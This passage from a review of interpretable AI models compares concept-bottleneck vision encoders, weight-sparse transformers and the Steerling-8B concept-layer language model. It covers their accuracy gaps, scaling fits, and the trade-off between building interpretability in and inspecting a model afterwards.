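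These links also improve the concepts' names. The vector for a detailed concept holds only what the broad concepts left out, so the word nearest to it can be absurd. The vector for baked potatoes alone was closest to "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. Adding the vector for its parent concept, "potatoes", gave the right name.

The table compares CFM with black boxes on two encoders. For classification, the black box is a linear probe on the original encoder, and for segmentation, it is the same smoothed encoder without the concept layer. Segmentation scores are the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over eight tests.

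| Task | Black box, CLIP ViT-B/16 | CFM | Gap (points) | Black box, SigLIP 2 (400 million) | CFM | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.2 | 78.9 | 1.3 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 1.4 |
| Places365 | 55.1 | 55.4 | −0.3 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 0.1 |
| Segmentation | 41.4 | 41.3 | 0.1 | 34.9 | 34.7 | 0.2 |

On ImageNet the gap hardly changes, but the relative excess error rises from 7% to 11% because the larger black box makes fewer mistakes. Most of the gap seems to come from the smoothing. With SigLIP 2, a probe on the smoothed features scores 86.4%, only 0.2 points above CFM, so the concept layer loses little accuracy. The larger encoder does worse on segmentation, where both the black box and CFM lose more than six points when SigLIP 2 replaces the smaller CLIP.

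The larger encoder also changed the concepts a little. Their overlap with labelled object parts fell from 43.4% to 39.4%, and a measure of how consistently each concept marks the same kind of thing fell from 0.56 to 0.50. In a study of the smaller encoder, people who saw each concept's top images rated more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent. Wittenmayer and colleagues did not repeat the study with SigLIP 2.

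A 2-billion-parameter Gemma connected to CFM wrote captions about as good as those from the same encoder without concepts. The language model receives only the vectors that the autoencoder reconstructs, so no visual information can bypass the concepts, which is a stronger guarantee than many concept bottlenecks offer. However, 12 concepts in each of 196 patches come to about 2,350 active entries per image, far more than anyone would check, and the guarantee doesn't cover how the language model combines them.

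Wittenmayer and colleagues also tried to remove objects from captions by suppressing the matching concepts, using 80 images for each object category. This removed trains from 76.9% of captions and cats from 78.0%, compared with 6.2% and 18.6% for a baseline that edited CLIP's features using the word for the object. For forks, it worked only 24% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the baseline. Averaged over all images, suppressing concepts beat the baseline by only 5 points. Evidently, a caption does not always depend on the concept named for the object. Nobody has yet tested CFM on answering questions about images, which its developers list as a next step.

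### Making a language model's weights readable

None of these systems has an interpretable language model, even though the language model contains most of the parameters. The most thorough attempt to build one is Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformer, in which nearly all weights are zero. It offers a kind of explanation that no vision model in this comparison does. For example, one network uses a mechanism with nine connections to decide whether a string in a Python program should end with a single or double quotation mark. One unit detects quotation marks, another records their type, and an attention step copies the type to the end of the string.

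Such an explanation can predict a network's mistakes. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. The network made this mistake, and so did ordinary dense networks of similar ability, which suggests that studying interpretable networks can reveal something about dense ones.

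*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these networks can each be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. The tests included Gao and colleagues' network for code and, as a control, a dense model with 70 million parameters.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and use as dense models with the same ability. They expect better software and training methods to help, but they don't think sparse networks of this kind will ever be as efficient as dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. The trade-off improves as the networks get wider, but that is of limited use while they need so much more computing than dense models.

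### Steerling-8B: a concept layer before the output

A much less demanding approach constrains only the last step. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter concept bottleneck model for text from the company Guide Labs. The company built a list of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them.

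An ordinary language model ends with a vector h that summarises the text so far, and scores each possible token y by the product of h with that token's weights W_y. Steerling first replaces h with a sum of three vectors: k, built from the labelled concepts; u, built from further concepts that the model found without labels; and a remainder ε. The score is then

score(y) = kᵀW_y + uᵀW_y + εᵀW_y,

and the first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. Suppose, with invented figures, that the token "contract" gets 3.0 from labelled concepts, 1.0 from unlabelled ones and 0.5 from the remainder. A user can see that "legal agreements" supplied 2.2 of the 3.0.

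Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute sizes of the three terms in Steerling's score and report that concepts, including unlabelled ones, account for 87.6% of the total. In the invented example, the figure would be 89%, although named concepts account for only 67%. The transformer that determines which concepts are active remains opaque, like the encoder in most concept bottlenecks for images. Steerling uses Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, to trace an output to the words of the prompt. It traces the output to training data by looking up similar passages, which Madsen and colleagues describe as a proxy for influence and not a causal account.

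In a forum discussion of the model *Steerling-8B*, one commenter objected that training a network to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The sum above addresses part of this objection, since changing a concept's contribution changes the score by exactly that amount. It does not rule out leakage, because the entry labelled "legal agreements" might carry other information that helps predict the next word, and the sum would still be exact. Some evidence comes from a language model's ratings of how well the tokens that each concept promotes fit its label, which averaged 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. That average is good, but many labels could still fit loosely.

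#### The cost at different sizes

To measure how much the concept layer worsens prediction, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of compute. They counted the concept layer's own computation, so each comparison is between models trained with the same total compute. They tested both autoregressive models, which write one token after another, and diffusion models like Steerling, which fill in masked tokens. For each type, they fitted a power law, loss ∝ C^α, to the lowest prediction loss reached with compute C.

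| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Madsen and colleagues summarise this as a small offset that does not grow with scale. But the offset is in the exponent, so the ratio between the two losses changes with scale. According to the fits, a thousandfold increase in computing lowers the interpretable autoregressive model's loss about 7% further than the ordinary model's, because 1,000^(−0.010) is 0.93. For the diffusion models, the difference is about 12%. Taken at face value, these fits mean the gap closes quite quickly with scale.

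Part of this narrowing comes from the design of the experiment. The concept list is the same length at every size, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling. That large share raises the loss of the smallest interpretable models and makes the curve look steeper, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. A second fit, which estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, gives 1.19 for the interpretable autoregressive models and 1.86 for the ordinary ones. That can hardly be right, because a constraint should not lower the best achievable loss. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the experiments do not determine how the two kinds of model compare at very large scale.

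Steerling itself is the best check. The second fit, based on the smaller diffusion models, predicted a loss of 2.61, and the finished model reached 2.72. Loss falls so slowly with compute that, on the fitted curve for ordinary autoregressive models, an improvement of 4%, the size of this difference, takes twice as much compute. On standard benchmarks, Steerling's average score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ in data and training, and there is no matching 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer. The performance gap at that size is therefore known only roughly. It is modest, and Steerling's smaller amount of training compute may explain some or all of it.

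The measures of interpretability also improved with scale. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and at keeping labelled and unlabelled ones separate, while more training text mainly improved the match between concepts and the tokens they promote. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose which kind of interpretability to favour. None of the four measures tests whether people understand the explanations better.

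### How far can the encoder results be extended?

ALOE's curve is the most encouraging for vision, but it ends at about 0.4 billion parameters. The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion, and the language models in the systems above have 2 to 9 billion.

If the trend continues to the largest DINOv3, the accuracy gap will be almost too small to measure on ImageNet. The gaps for the three sizes that Maser and colleagues converted were 0.92, 0.32 and 0.28 points. A power law fitted to all three predicts a gap of 0.06 points at 6.7 billion parameters, while one fitted to the last two predicts 0.2. With a paired standard error of about 0.09 points, the first gap would be indistinguishable from zero and the second barely detectable. Conversion at that size might well preserve ImageNet accuracy but still lose details that a multimodal system needs, such as small print or the exact position of an object.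 Tests that use individual patches would be more informative.

The trend also depends on the method. ALOE's gap on SigLIP 2 shrinks between the Base and Large sizes, whereas CFM's gap is the same on a 400-million-parameter encoder as on one a fifth the size. There is no scaling curve for Sparse CLIP. Böhle and colleagues' largest B-cos networks were already harder to train, and very large ones may be too.

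Even if the curve continued, ALOE would make interpretable encoders easier to obtain but would not replace black-box training, because it needs a finished black-box encoder to copy. Outsiders can convert an encoder only if its owner releases the weights. The converted encoder also inherits what the original learned, including any shortcuts, though its explanations may help people find them.

A small gap for encoders also does not imply a small gap for language models. An encoder's explanation has to account for one image, and a map of pixel contributions suits that task. A language model's answer can depend on several steps of reasoning, on facts that are not in the prompt, and on its own earlier words. The two language-model results suggest that the penalty depends heavily on how much of the computation is constrained. Steerling constrains the final step and loses perhaps a few per cent,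 while weight sparsity constrains every connection and multiplies the compute required by a hundred or more.

### Building transparency in or adding it afterwards

Madsen and colleagues argue for building interpretability into a model, because tools that inspect a finished model explain something that was never trained to be explained. A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce a network's activity with features that play no part in its decisions, and a model's written reasoning can be plausible even if it did not produce the answer. If the concepts are part of the computation, at least the first two doubts are easier to settle, because a user can change a concept and see the result.

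The main arguments for interpreting models after training are that the tools work on models people already use, need no agreement from whoever trains them, and don't make the models less capable. The tools can also focus on the behaviour that matters most, whereas a constraint built into a model has to be chosen before anyone knows what will need explaining.

An after-the-fact tool that is sometimes wrong can still catch problems, as long as people don't assume a model is safe because the tool found none. When someone must be able to justify a decision, such as a medical diagnosis, an explanation that might not describe the real computation is much less useful, and it may be worth losing a few tenths of a point in accuracy to get built-in interpretability. Vision encoders now lose roughly that much. There is no comparable option for large language models, since the only built-in constraint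 tested at 8 billion parameters leaves most of the model opaque.

Gao and colleagues have tried an intermediate approach. They train a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with small "bridge" networks that convert each network's activity into the other's at every layer. They then change a readable unit in the sparse network and use the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense one. When they altered the unit for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second edit, meant to make the dense model predict a colon at the end of a line, had a weaker effect. Both networks had only four layers. For frontier models, Gao and colleagues suggest bridging only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, which would avoid the need for a readable copy of the whole model.
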